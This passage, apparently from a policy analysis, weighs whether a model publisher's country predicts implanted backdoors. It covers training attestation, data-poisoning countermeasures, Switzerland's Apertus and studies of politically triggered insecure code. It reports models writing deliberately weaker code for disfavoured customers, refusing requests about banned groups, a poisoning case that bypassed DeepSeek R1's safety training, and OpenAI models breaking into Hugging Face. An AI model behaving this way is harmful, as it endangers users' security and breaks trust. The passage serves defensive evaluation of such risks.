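The model is harmful even though everything in the attestation is true. If nobody notices the examples in *D*, the firm will stop at the third point and may trust the model more than before.

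Attestation makes a search of *D* more worthwhile. In the earlier illustration, 10 in 10,000 models from foreign publishers contained a harmful implant, of which insiders caused 3, owners 1 and states 6. Suppose searchers find 30% of the implants whose examples are in the published data. Without attestation, dishonest owners and states can leave their examples out, so searchers find only 30% of the insiders' implants, and the risk falls from 10 to 9.1 in 10,000. With attestation, the published data must include all the examples, so searchers find 30% of all the implants, and the risk falls to 7 in 10,000. If searchers could find none of the implants, attestation would not change the risk.

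*C* needs inspection too, because an attacker can influence a model through the selection and order of its training data. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own attestation, since *W* could inherit a backdoor from it.

To make poisoning harder, Zingg and colleagues suggest that the publisher commit to a large pool of data, then use a public source of random numbers to choose which documents to train on and in what order. If a tenth of the pool were chosen, an attacker who needed 250 poisoned documents in the training data would have to plant about 2,500, leaving more for searchers to find. This too depends on proof that the publisher trained on the chosen documents.

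### Who vouches for the attester

Intel and Nvidia are American companies, and if the US government obtained their signing keys, it could forge attestation reports. A Chinese ministry would therefore have reason to doubt an American model attested by American chips. An American agency checking a DeepSeek model would worry less, because DeepSeek can't easily get Intel to falsify a report. But if DeepSeek trained on Chinese chips, the attestation would come from a company with the same duty to help Chinese intelligence as DeepSeek.

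Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this dependence on a few chip makers a serious problem for international verification. They expect chips designed for verification to take six to ten years to develop and install.

An auditor's nationality can also affect trust. GCHQ, which oversaw the inspection of Huawei, also spies on foreign communications. A buyer in a third country might wonder whether British inspectors would report every flaw or keep some for GCHQ's use. Even mathematical proofs can require some trust in people. Some proof systems use public constants, and whoever created the constants could forge proofs by keeping a secret number. Dual_EC carried a similar risk from a retained secret.

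One safeguard against a government getting its inspectors to hide a backdoor is to require approval from inspectors in rival countries. Suppose each of two governments has a 10% chance of getting its own inspectors to hide one. If the governments act independently, the chance that both sets of inspectors hide it is 1%. But each government might also reject sound models for political reasons. If each independently does so 10% of the time, 19% of sound models would be rejected.

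Disputes between attesters are easier to settle when the attesters repeat recorded training steps. If American and Chinese bodies get different results for one step of OPEN-1B, anyone can repeat that step and see who is right.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way for parties that distrust each other to verify AI computation. Devices on the network record what the computers do, and inspectors later rerun a random sample of the computations in rooms with no outside connection. Only a few simple components, such as those that compute hashes, need to be trustworthy. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative new technology. But rival attesters could all correctly confirm that the dataset *D* produced the weights *W* and all overlook the same trigger in *D*.

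### What publishers would have to reveal

| Method | What the publisher reveals | Whom or what the buyer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed records | Its suppliers and the hashes of their files | Each supplier, and the publisher not to add anything |
| Inside audit | Data, code and logs, but only to the auditors | The auditors and their government |
| Public re-running, as with OPEN-1B | Data, code and saved copies of the model | That honest people repeat enough steps |
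| Signed training record, as in Liu and Sharma's method | The record, while the data can stay private | The attesting program on the publisher's machine |
| Secure hardware | Hashes, plus the data and code if the public is to inspect them | The chip makers and the physical security of the machines |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Hashes and usually the training procedure | The mathematics and any public constants |

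Training procedures are often trade secrets. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), zero-knowledge proofs of training generally don't hide the procedure, because it is part of what the public checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want their version to keep the model's design private.

A publisher that keeps *D* secret can still prove some facts about it. The method in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) lets it prove that every example came from an approved collection and that it skipped no updates. Buyers see the hashes and the result, but not the examples. Liu and Sharma's records let a buyer check whether a particular sample was in the training data. This would help a buyer who already suspected a certain text, but the payments firm would have to guess what the engineer had written.

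A publisher that can't release its data, for example because of copyright, could let auditors from several countries search *D* on its premises. It could then use secure hardware or a zero-knowledge proof to show the public that this same *D* produced *W*. This would prevent it from showing the auditors one dataset and training on another.

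## National and fully open models as an alternative to foreign publishers

For most governments, every leading publisher is foreign. A government with reason to distrust both the United States and China gains little by replacing a Chinese model with an American one, so several countries have paid for models of their own. Zingg and colleagues distinguish two aims for these sovereign models. One is control over the model a country already runs, including who can use, inspect and change it. The other is the ability to build new models, or at least to get the necessary parts without depending on one supplier.

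Downloading open weights achieves most of the first aim, but an Argentine ministry that runs Qwen on its own machines still relies on Alibaba for the next version. To end that reliance, Argentina would need to be able to build models itself.

### How governments restricted access in 2026

The 2026 American restrictions affected closed models. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) summarises CNBC's reporting that an export restriction had forced Anthropic to halt its activities for two weeks. Anthropic then got permission to release its Mythos 5 model to specific federal agencies and companies, but Fable 5 was still unavailable on 1 July. OpenAI scaled back the launch of its GPT 5.6 models at the government's request. Zingg and colleagues describe the controls on the two Anthropic models as temporary.

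China may restrict open weights. Sharma (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* in September that Beijing was "reportedly weighing" export controls on the weights of Chinese laboratories' most advanced models. This evidence is second-hand, and Sharma doesn't describe any decision.

A foreign customer of a closed model can lose access to it overnight, whereas a Chinese export control on open weights would leave every downloaded copy working. Sharma argues that countries depend less on the weights they have than on "the next release they don't have." How much this dependence matters varies by use. A translation service could run on today's weights for years, but a team defending a power grid against attackers with newer models probably could not.

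Neither case is evidence about implanted behavior.

### Switzerland's Apertus

Apertus is one of the world's largest fully open language models, according to CSCS (2026), the Swiss national supercomputing centre. CSCS built it with ETH Zurich and EPFL, the country's two federal technical universities. They released the first version in September 2025 and the latest, Apertus 1.5, on 24 July 2026. It comes in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

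*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in over 1,000 languages. For the new version, the team trained the smaller model on about 4 trillion more tokens and the larger one on 2 trillion, including images and audio. They used only publicly available data and, where possible, left out web pages whose owners had told crawlers to stay away, even if the owners did so after the pages had been crawled.

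The team then fine-tuned both models on sample conversations, rewarded correct answers on mathematics, coding and other tasks, and trained the models to prefer highly rated answers. Finally, they trained the smaller model to follow a published charter of values.

The larger model needed 512 nodes of CSCS's Alps supercomputer, each with four Nvidia GH200 chips. The additional pre-training of both models took about 2 million chip-hours and 1.1 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and the whole project had an allocation of 9 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the allocation would be worth $22.5 million, not counting salaries or the first version's training. That is far below the hundreds of millions of dollars a leading model costs. Computing time was still scarce, and the team trained the larger model on only half the planned extra tokens so that they could start on the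 next Apertus.

The Apertus team has made the weights, intermediate checkpoints, training code and a list of every dataset available to download. Public AI, the model's official international host, promises Apertus 2 in "months, not years" in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The developers urge users on Swiss AI's download page, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, to install new weights every six months, partly because they remove personal data on request. A careful user therefore has to test new weights twice a year.

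### How Apertus compares with leading models

Xu and colleagues tested the larger Apertus against other open models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Apertus 1.5 70B | EuroLLM 22B | Ai2's Olmo 3.1 32B | Google's Gemma 4 31B | Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 56.4 | 49.1 | 66.0 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
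| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 64.0 | 43.2 | 79.6 | 96.4 | 89.6 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 70.3 | 51.6 | 86.9 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.8 | 71.2 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Questions about Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 69.8 | 66.3 | 61.4 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 have less than half as many weights as Apertus but beat it on every test, even the one about Switzerland. Some open models are stronger still, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 40 times as many weights as Apertus.

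Openness alone doesn't explain the gap, because Olmo is also fully open and does much better than Apertus at mathematics and coding. With reasoning switched on, Apertus scored 21.7% on a 2025 mathematics competition, while Olmo's reasoning version scored 78.8%.

When models translated Swiss government texts between English, German, French and Italian, an automatic tool rated the smaller Apertus within 0.6 points of Gemma 4 in all 12 directions. The canton of Ticino already uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without a commercial provider, and it gives up little quality by doing so. A government would give up far more if it used Apertus as an agent to find flaws in its software.

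Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies." If foreign publishers stopped releasing weights, Switzerland's best model for difficult work would probably still be a foreign one that somebody had already downloaded. But through Apertus, the country has gained a team that knows how to train its next model.

### Building on a foreign base

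EuroLLM was also built from scratch, by universities and companies from several European countries, to cover all the EU's official languages. It scores below Apertus on every test in the table. But in the same translation test, it came within 0.3 points of Gemma 4 in every translation direction, with fewer weights.

Singapore's SEA-LION includes versions built on foreign models. Zingg and colleagues list its first version as a model with open data, but the developers made the third by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2, and a later version starts from Alibaba's Qwen. Sharma calls this mix of American and Chinese bases a sophisticated hedge against depending on either country. Singapore announced S$70 million for the wider programme in 2023. Bulgaria's BgGPT also builds on Gemma 2, and Britain's Jupiter-N-120B builds on an Nvidia model.

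Starting from a foreign base saves most of the cost of training and usually gives a more capable model. But backdoors can survive further training, so the result may contain whatever the foreign publisher implanted, as well as anything the national team adds. Let *b* be the risk in the base model, *s* the chance that an implanted behavior survives the further training, and *a* the risk that the national team adds. When these risks are small, the total is roughly

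*s* × *b* + *a*.

In the earlier illustration, an American model carried a risk of 8 in 10,000 for the Argentine ministry, and a domestic publisher carried 5. If 70% of implants survive, a national model on an American base carries 0.7 × 8 + 5, or 10.6 in 10,000, which is more than the American model alone. The domestic team's added risk, *a*, may be lower than 5 if the team does only the later training, but it would have to be below 2.4 for the national model to be safer than its base.

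A national model built on a foreign base model can be worth having for its knowledge of Thai or Bulgarian, but it may be worse protection against implanted behavior than using the base model directly.

### What Apertus takes from abroad

Apertus has no foreign base model, but much of what went into it came from other countries:

| What the team used | Main foreign sources | What the supplier could do |
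|---|---|---|
| Chips and network equipment | Nvidia and HPE | The US could block new supplies, but existing machines would keep working |
| Some of the pre-training text and code | Datasets from Nvidia and others | Pass on poisoned text, though outsiders can search it |
| Worked solutions for fine-tuning | Models from Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Google | Pass on traits of those models |
| Scores for competing answers | Alibaba's Qwen | Favour some kinds of answer over others |
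| Download site | Hugging Face | Block users, while hashes would expose an altered file |

The scores are the hardest of these to audit. In one stage of training, the process worked like this:

1. Apertus wrote several answers to each prompt, 12 in the case of the smaller model.
2. A Qwen model scored each answer for helpfulness.
3. Training made the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely.

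The team repeated this for 242,688 prompts, so Qwen scored about 2.9 million of the smaller model's answers. If Qwen gave higher scores to answers that avoided criticising Beijing, Apertus could learn to avoid it too. An auditor searching the published datasets might not find any text that caused this, because Apertus would have written every answer itself. There is no evidence that this happened. The team could check for it by having an American model score a sample of the same answers and examining where its scores differ from Qwen's.

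Qwen also gave the smaller model feedback on how well it followed the Swiss charter. The team had tried letting Apertus criticise its own answers, which made it follow the charter better, with a win rate of 73.2% compared with 67.4%. But self-criticism lowered its mathematics performance by about 3%, so the team chose Qwen. They gave up some independence for a more capable model, and other national teams will face the same choice.

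Alibaba can't see the data or withdraw its models, because the team ran them on the Alps supercomputer. Not every country has such a machine. Sharma notes that sovereign AI projects in Africa rely heavily on American cloud companies, which could cut them off. In 2025, Malaysia announced a sovereign AI system that consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Zingg and colleagues think finding a model is often the easiest part, while data centres, energy and skilled people are harder to get.

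National model projects often rely on skilled people from abroad. More than 100 people contributed to Apertus 1.5, and ETH Zurich and EPFL recruit worldwide. Excluding foreigners would make the team smaller and weaker, and a Swiss employee could still tamper with the model. A government worried about staff would do better to require a second person to approve changes to the training data.

### Insiders and the home government

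A country that builds its own model doesn't have to rely on a foreign publisher, but somebody still has access to the training data. A mistake in the Apertus project shows how easily that data can change without anyone noticing at first. The text for the smaller model's first training run was spread across several people's personal directories with no complete list, so the launch scripts missed the high-quality English web pages and the mathematics and code. The model scored worse on tests, and the team restarted training with the full data.

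Nobody had done this on purpose, but the same tests would probably have missed an insider adding a few hundred poisoned examples, because those wouldn't have lowered the scores. The team now describes freezing the list of datasets before each stage, which gives reviewers a fixed list to check.

Apertus also picked up flaws from outside data. Some image captions in a public dataset still contained parts of the instructions given to a captioning model, and Apertus occasionally repeated them. The automatic checks missed this, and the team found it by inspecting the model's output. In some languages, Apertus also names another company as its maker, perhaps because it learned from web pages that other models had written. These faults are harmless, but a poisoned document would enter the training data the same way.

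A domestic model gives the home government one clear advantage, which is that its own courts and police can investigate if somebody finds an implant. The risk of an implant in the first place depends on the team that builds the model. In the earlier figures, a domestic publisher with weak internal checks carried a risk of 10 in 10,000, the same as the Chinese publisher. A university project with many contributors and a small security budget might be closer to 10 than to 5.

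The home government could also interfere with a national model. A ministry may not mind, but an opposition newspaper in the same country has reason to. If the newspaper estimates the chance of interference by its own state at 4 in 10,000 instead of 1, the national model carries a risk of 8 in 10,000 for the newspaper, the same as the American model did for the ministry. The Basel news site Bajour runs Apertus on local machines to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who contradict themselves. Its journalists can at least look up how the state-funded universities trained the model. Buyers in other countries also have to decide how far to trust Switzerland, where foreign intelligence agencies once secretly owned the encryption company Crypto AG.

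### Using several publishers or sharing a model

A country that can't afford its own model can protect its supply by using models from rival countries. If the US and China each had a 10% chance of cutting off new releases in a given year, and decided independently, the chance of losing both that year would be 1%. The suppliers need to be in different countries, though. Sharma describes how Ethiopia, after relying on China's ZTE for its phone network, split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei. This restored some bargaining power, but Beijing had influence over both companies.

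Splitting the work between two models protects less against implanted behavior. With implant risks of 10 and 8 in 10,000, the chance that at least one model contains an implant is about 18 in 10,000, higher than for either alone. But an implant in one model can affect only part of the work.

Having one model check the other's work is more useful. If the risks were independent, both models would contain implants only about once in 1.25 million cases. But the checker also has to detect the flaw. If it catches half of the security holes the first model writes, checking only halves the risk, and it adds to computing costs. Apertus would also be a questionable check on Qwen, because Qwen models wrote some of Apertus's training examples and scored its answers.

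Countries can also build a model together, as the European teams behind EuroLLM did. If ten countries split a computing bill the size of Apertus's, $22.5 million, each would pay $2.25 million. They could require staff from two countries to approve every change to the training data, so that no single government could alter the model by pressuring its own engineers. But more people would have access to the project, and it could stall if an important partner left or the members disagreed about political content.

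Continuing from another developer's fully open model may be the cheapest way to start. Zingg and colleagues note that published data and training code make it easier for a country to train its own model. In EPFL's *Apertus*, Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, calls the first release a "blueprint" for a sovereign model. Argentina could take the Apertus checkpoint from before fine-tuning, search the data behind it, and add its own text and sample answers. This would avoid most of the material that came from Qwen and Kimi, and Argentina could choose a different model to score the answers.

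## How much the publisher's country predicts, and when it should decide

A ministry choosing between Apertus, Qwen and Gemma needs to know whether a publisher's country helps predict implanted behavior, and how much it would lose by choosing badly. Supporters and critics of country-of-origin rules disagree mainly about these two questions.

### Known backdoors in major models

According to Drecksler's *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), Viola Zhou of the news site Rest of World reported in August 2026 that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model. American officials were already citing backdoors as a reason for restrictions. As of December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues knew of no verified case in an advanced AI system from any country. Later suspicions about two Qwen models may have innocent explanations. The Chinese publisher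 DeepSeek was the victim in the nearest thing to a confirmed case, in which an outsider's text got into its training data and let users bypass the safety training of its R1 model.

The count of proven cases is therefore zero for every country, but that is consistent with very different numbers of actual backdoors. Suppose China and the United States have each published 50 major models, and that five of the Chinese ones and one of the American ones contain a backdoor. If outsiders have a 10% chance of finding and proving each backdoor, the chance that they have proved none of the six is 0.9⁶, or 53%. The public record could easily look as it does now whether Chinese models were five times as likely as American ones to contain a backdoor or equally likely. Neither critics nor supporters of country rules can use the record to show whether Chinese models are clean or worse than American ones.

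Even a first discovery would be hard to interpret, because researchers don't examine every country's models equally closely. If they tested Chinese models four times as thoroughly, they might find several times as many backdoors in them even if the true rates were the same. Outsiders also can't scan the weights of the leading closed American models.

### Political bias and insecure code

Tests find political differences between models from different countries. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. But a model's bias doesn't always match its publisher's nationality. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI models can’t hallucinate away Chinese censorship*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both American, gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. *Made-in China, Thinking in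 America* (2025), which compared how models answered surveys about values, reports that American values persist in Chinese models.

Visible political bias in a Chinese model is weak evidence that its publisher has implanted a hidden trigger, because Chinese rules push every publisher with a public chatbot towards the state's political line, whether or not the publisher is honest. The bias does confirm that Chinese publishers obey their government about content, which makes obedience to a secret order somewhat more plausible, but it doesn't help a buyer work out which publishers, if any, have received such an order.

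The bias can also do damage by itself. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks, each with 121 descriptions of the customer, and tried every combination five times, for 30,250 prompts in all. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt didn't describe a customer, and 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. It refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a complete answer. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights without DeepSeek's app, so this behavior came from the weights.

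CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It finds it more plausible that political training taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad, and that this association affected the code it wrote. Consistent with this, Luria found that removing Qwen3-Coder's political training closed its security gaps. Before that, asking the model for secure code didn't help. With that instruction, apps for a US defense contractor were still 27% more likely to be hackable than apps for a customer the prompt didn't describe.

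It is unclear how easily other users could make such a repair. Fedasiuk told Rest of World that people can train the censorship out after release, but China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* describes developers who struggled to remove it.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese models are risky "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger." This fits insecure code that nobody intended, but testers can measure that risk in each model, so a buyer doesn't have to guess it from the publisher's country.

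### The missing comparison

In May 2026 the American government contractor Booz Allen gave the same programming tasks to four Chinese models and one American model. Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* reports how the number of vulnerabilities changed when the prompt described the customer as a US government agency:

| Model | Change in vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
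| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | 0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

None of the models wrote a backdoor into the code. Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code* acknowledges that there is no proof the flaws were intentional. One of the company's staff compared the code to a castle wall with weaker mortar but no secret gate. Booz Allen still wants the government and critical infrastructure operators to ban the Chinese models.

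Its results give little support for judging models by country alone. The four Chinese models differ from each other far more than Kimi differs from Claude. Kimi's code also had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. A rule against Chinese models would therefore have excluded the model that scored best. CAISI, the centre at NIST that tests AI models, also found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open models it had evaluated.

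The smaller changes in the table could be due to chance. Because the models refused so many requests, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities, about 200 per model. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) varied the demographic description of the user and checked 16,117 programs by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It found between 34 and 71 security issues for each description, compared with 48 when no description was given, and no systematic pattern. One description therefore had 48% more issues than the baseline with no sign of a real effect. Qwen's 130% change is harder to attribute to chance, particularly since Luria found a similar gap in the same model family.

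The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told Fox News that Booz Allen's prompts were unnatural, because a real government agent would be unlikely to tell the model who they work for. Booz Allen replied that adding such context is good practice in testing, and that ordinary developers do mention their customers.

A much larger study shows that raw differences can mislead. In *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) tested 30.7 million programs from seven American and French models told to act as people of different genders, occupations and countries. In 12 of 14 comparisons, country at first seemed to make the biggest difference to how the code was written. But the team had fewer programs for each country than for each gender or occupation, which exaggerates chance differences. After they corrected for this, the typical difference between countries was no larger than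 chance would produce. They didn't test any Chinese models or measure security.

Nobody seems to have run the same security tests on several publishers from each of several countries. Booz Allen tested only one American model, Claude, which can't represent all American models. It may differ from Qwen for reasons unrelated to nationality, such as its size or its maker's spending on security. Sending the same five models a million more prompts wouldn't solve this. A better study would also include Chinese and Iranian customers, to test whether American models write worse code for US adversaries. It would still test only the triggers that the testers thought of.

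A publisher's nationality is also only a rough guide to who shaped its model. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees cited a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories.

An American buyer can reasonably assume a higher risk of tampering from a Chinese publisher, because Beijing has motives to tamper and the publisher has a legal duty to help the state. But no data show whether the risk is ten times as high or only slightly higher.

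### A rule for accepting or rejecting a model

Let *p* be the chance that a model contains an implanted behavior that somebody uses against the buyer, *L* the loss if that happens, and *b* the benefit of using the model instead of doing without one. On average, using the model gains the buyer *b* and costs *p* × *L*, so the buyer should reject it when

*p* × *L* > *b*.

The earlier formula, (*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*, compared two models. This one tests whether a model is worth using at all, so every candidate can fail it.

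Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 2% for publisher A and 0.2% for publisher B, that the whole difference comes from their countries, and that either model brings a benefit of 10.

| Loss if it happens (*L*) | Expected loss with A | Expected loss with B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.2 | Both pass |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2 | Only B passes |
| 10,000 | 200 | 20 | Both fail |

A publisher's model is acceptable as long as the loss *L* is below *b*/*p*, which is 500 for A and 5,000 for B. Country therefore affects which models are acceptable only when *L* is between 500 and 5,000. Below that range, B is still slightly safer. At a loss of 100, the difference is worth 1.8, so a buyer should choose A if it is cheaper or better by more than that.

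The width of the middle range depends on how well a publisher's country predicts tampering. If *p* were 1% for B instead of 0.2%, the range would shrink to between 500 and 1,000. If the two publishers were equally risky, the range would disappear.

### A translation tool, a coding agent and a military system

Suppose the figures are in thousands of dollars. A museum that translates its public web pages might lose $100,000 if an implanted behavior corrupted them, so it can use either model. A foreign ministry that used the same tool to translate treaty drafts could lose much more and would have to work out its own figures.

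A company's coding agent can read private code and change products that customers use. If a security hole would cost the company $1 million, only B passes without a review. If the company's engineers review the code for $3,000 and catch 80% of the implanted flaws, the expected loss with A falls from $20,000 to $4,000, and A passes with $3,000 to spare. B passes with $8,000 to spare without a review, so the company should choose A only if A saves more than $5,000 in other ways.

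For a military system with a possible loss of $10 million, both models fail. The real risk is probably higher, because *p* depends on the target as well as the publisher. An attacker who must choose a trigger before release has more reason to target an army than a museum, and a foreign agency could recruit an engineer at B's publisher. To use B, the military would have to reduce *p* below 0.1% or *L* below $5 million. It could inspect the training data and the publisher's internal controls, keep the model off the network and require people to approve its actions. If that isn't enough, it should do the job without either model.

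Break-even is also too lenient a standard when the buyer couldn't survive the loss. A hospital that would have to close after one attack should want a much larger margin.

Hussein Abbass, who teaches AI at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, has suggested a system that fits this reasoning. Under his proposal, as Drecksler reports it, each country would classify models by appropriate use, much as it classifies films by age.

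### What a ban would cost

A ban on Chinese models would apply to the museum and the army alike. One drawback is that users would have to pay more. DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Fable 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. This comparison exaggerates the cost of a ban, since a company that lost DeepSeek could switch to something cheaper than Fable 5. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, is a more realistic example. Its chief executive said that running models like GLM-5.2 and Kimi had helped cut its AI spending nearly in half, even though it was using more tokens.

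A ban would also remove competitors. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 Chinese releases that ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Without those rivals, American publishers would have less reason to cut prices or answer customers' questions about security.

Many people could evade a ban by downloading copies from other sites. Tom's Hardware points out that regulators would have trouble detecting a company that ran the weights on machines with no internet connection. Some people would break the rule without realising it. One venture capitalist told Booz Allen's staff that his firm didn't use Chinese models but did use Kimi, which is Chinese. If researchers later found a trigger in a banned model, it would also be hard to warn companies that had hidden their use of it.

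The models that remained legal might then get more trust than they deserve. An American supplier's model can still write insecure code, so a company that stopped reviewing code because its supplier was American could lose more to ordinary flaws than it gained in protection from backdoors. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) observes that Washington and Beijing spent that week arguing about whose models people should use, while the more important news was what a model had done.

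### When everyone depends on one model

The rule above treats each buyer separately, but an implant in a popular model could harm many buyers at once. Suppose 100 banks can either all use one approved publisher with a 0.5% risk of an implant, or split evenly among ten publishers, each with an independent 1% risk. An average of half a bank is compromised with the single publisher and one bank with the ten, so the single publisher looks better.

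But if many banks fail together, customers can't turn to another bank, and the damage may grow faster than the number of failures. Suppose it grows with the square of that number, so that ten simultaneous failures cause 100 units of damage and 100 cause 10,000. The expected damage is then 50 units with one publisher and about 11 with ten, so the banks are safer as a group with the ten riskier publishers. An individual bank has little reason to consider this when it chooses a model, which gives regulators a reason to intervene.

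A second supplier can also help after an attack, as GLM-5.2 did when American models refused to help Hugging Face. But using several brands doesn't help if they share a base model. According to Luria, the legal company Harvey's new model is built on China's Kimi, like Cursor's, and Thomson Reuters' model descends from Qwen, another Chinese model, which Airbnb also uses. Distillation can pass on flaws too. CrowdStrike found R1's bias, often in a more extreme form, in a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. A rare trigger might not spread as easily as a general bias, though.

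Concentration is also a reason not to rely too heavily on Chinese models. They were the base for 63% of the new derivative models on Hugging Face in September 2025, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. But a ban that pushed everyone towards two or three American suppliers would recreate the problem with different publishers. A bank regulator could instead limit how many banks rely on the same base model, whether it is Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, counting derivatives together with the original.
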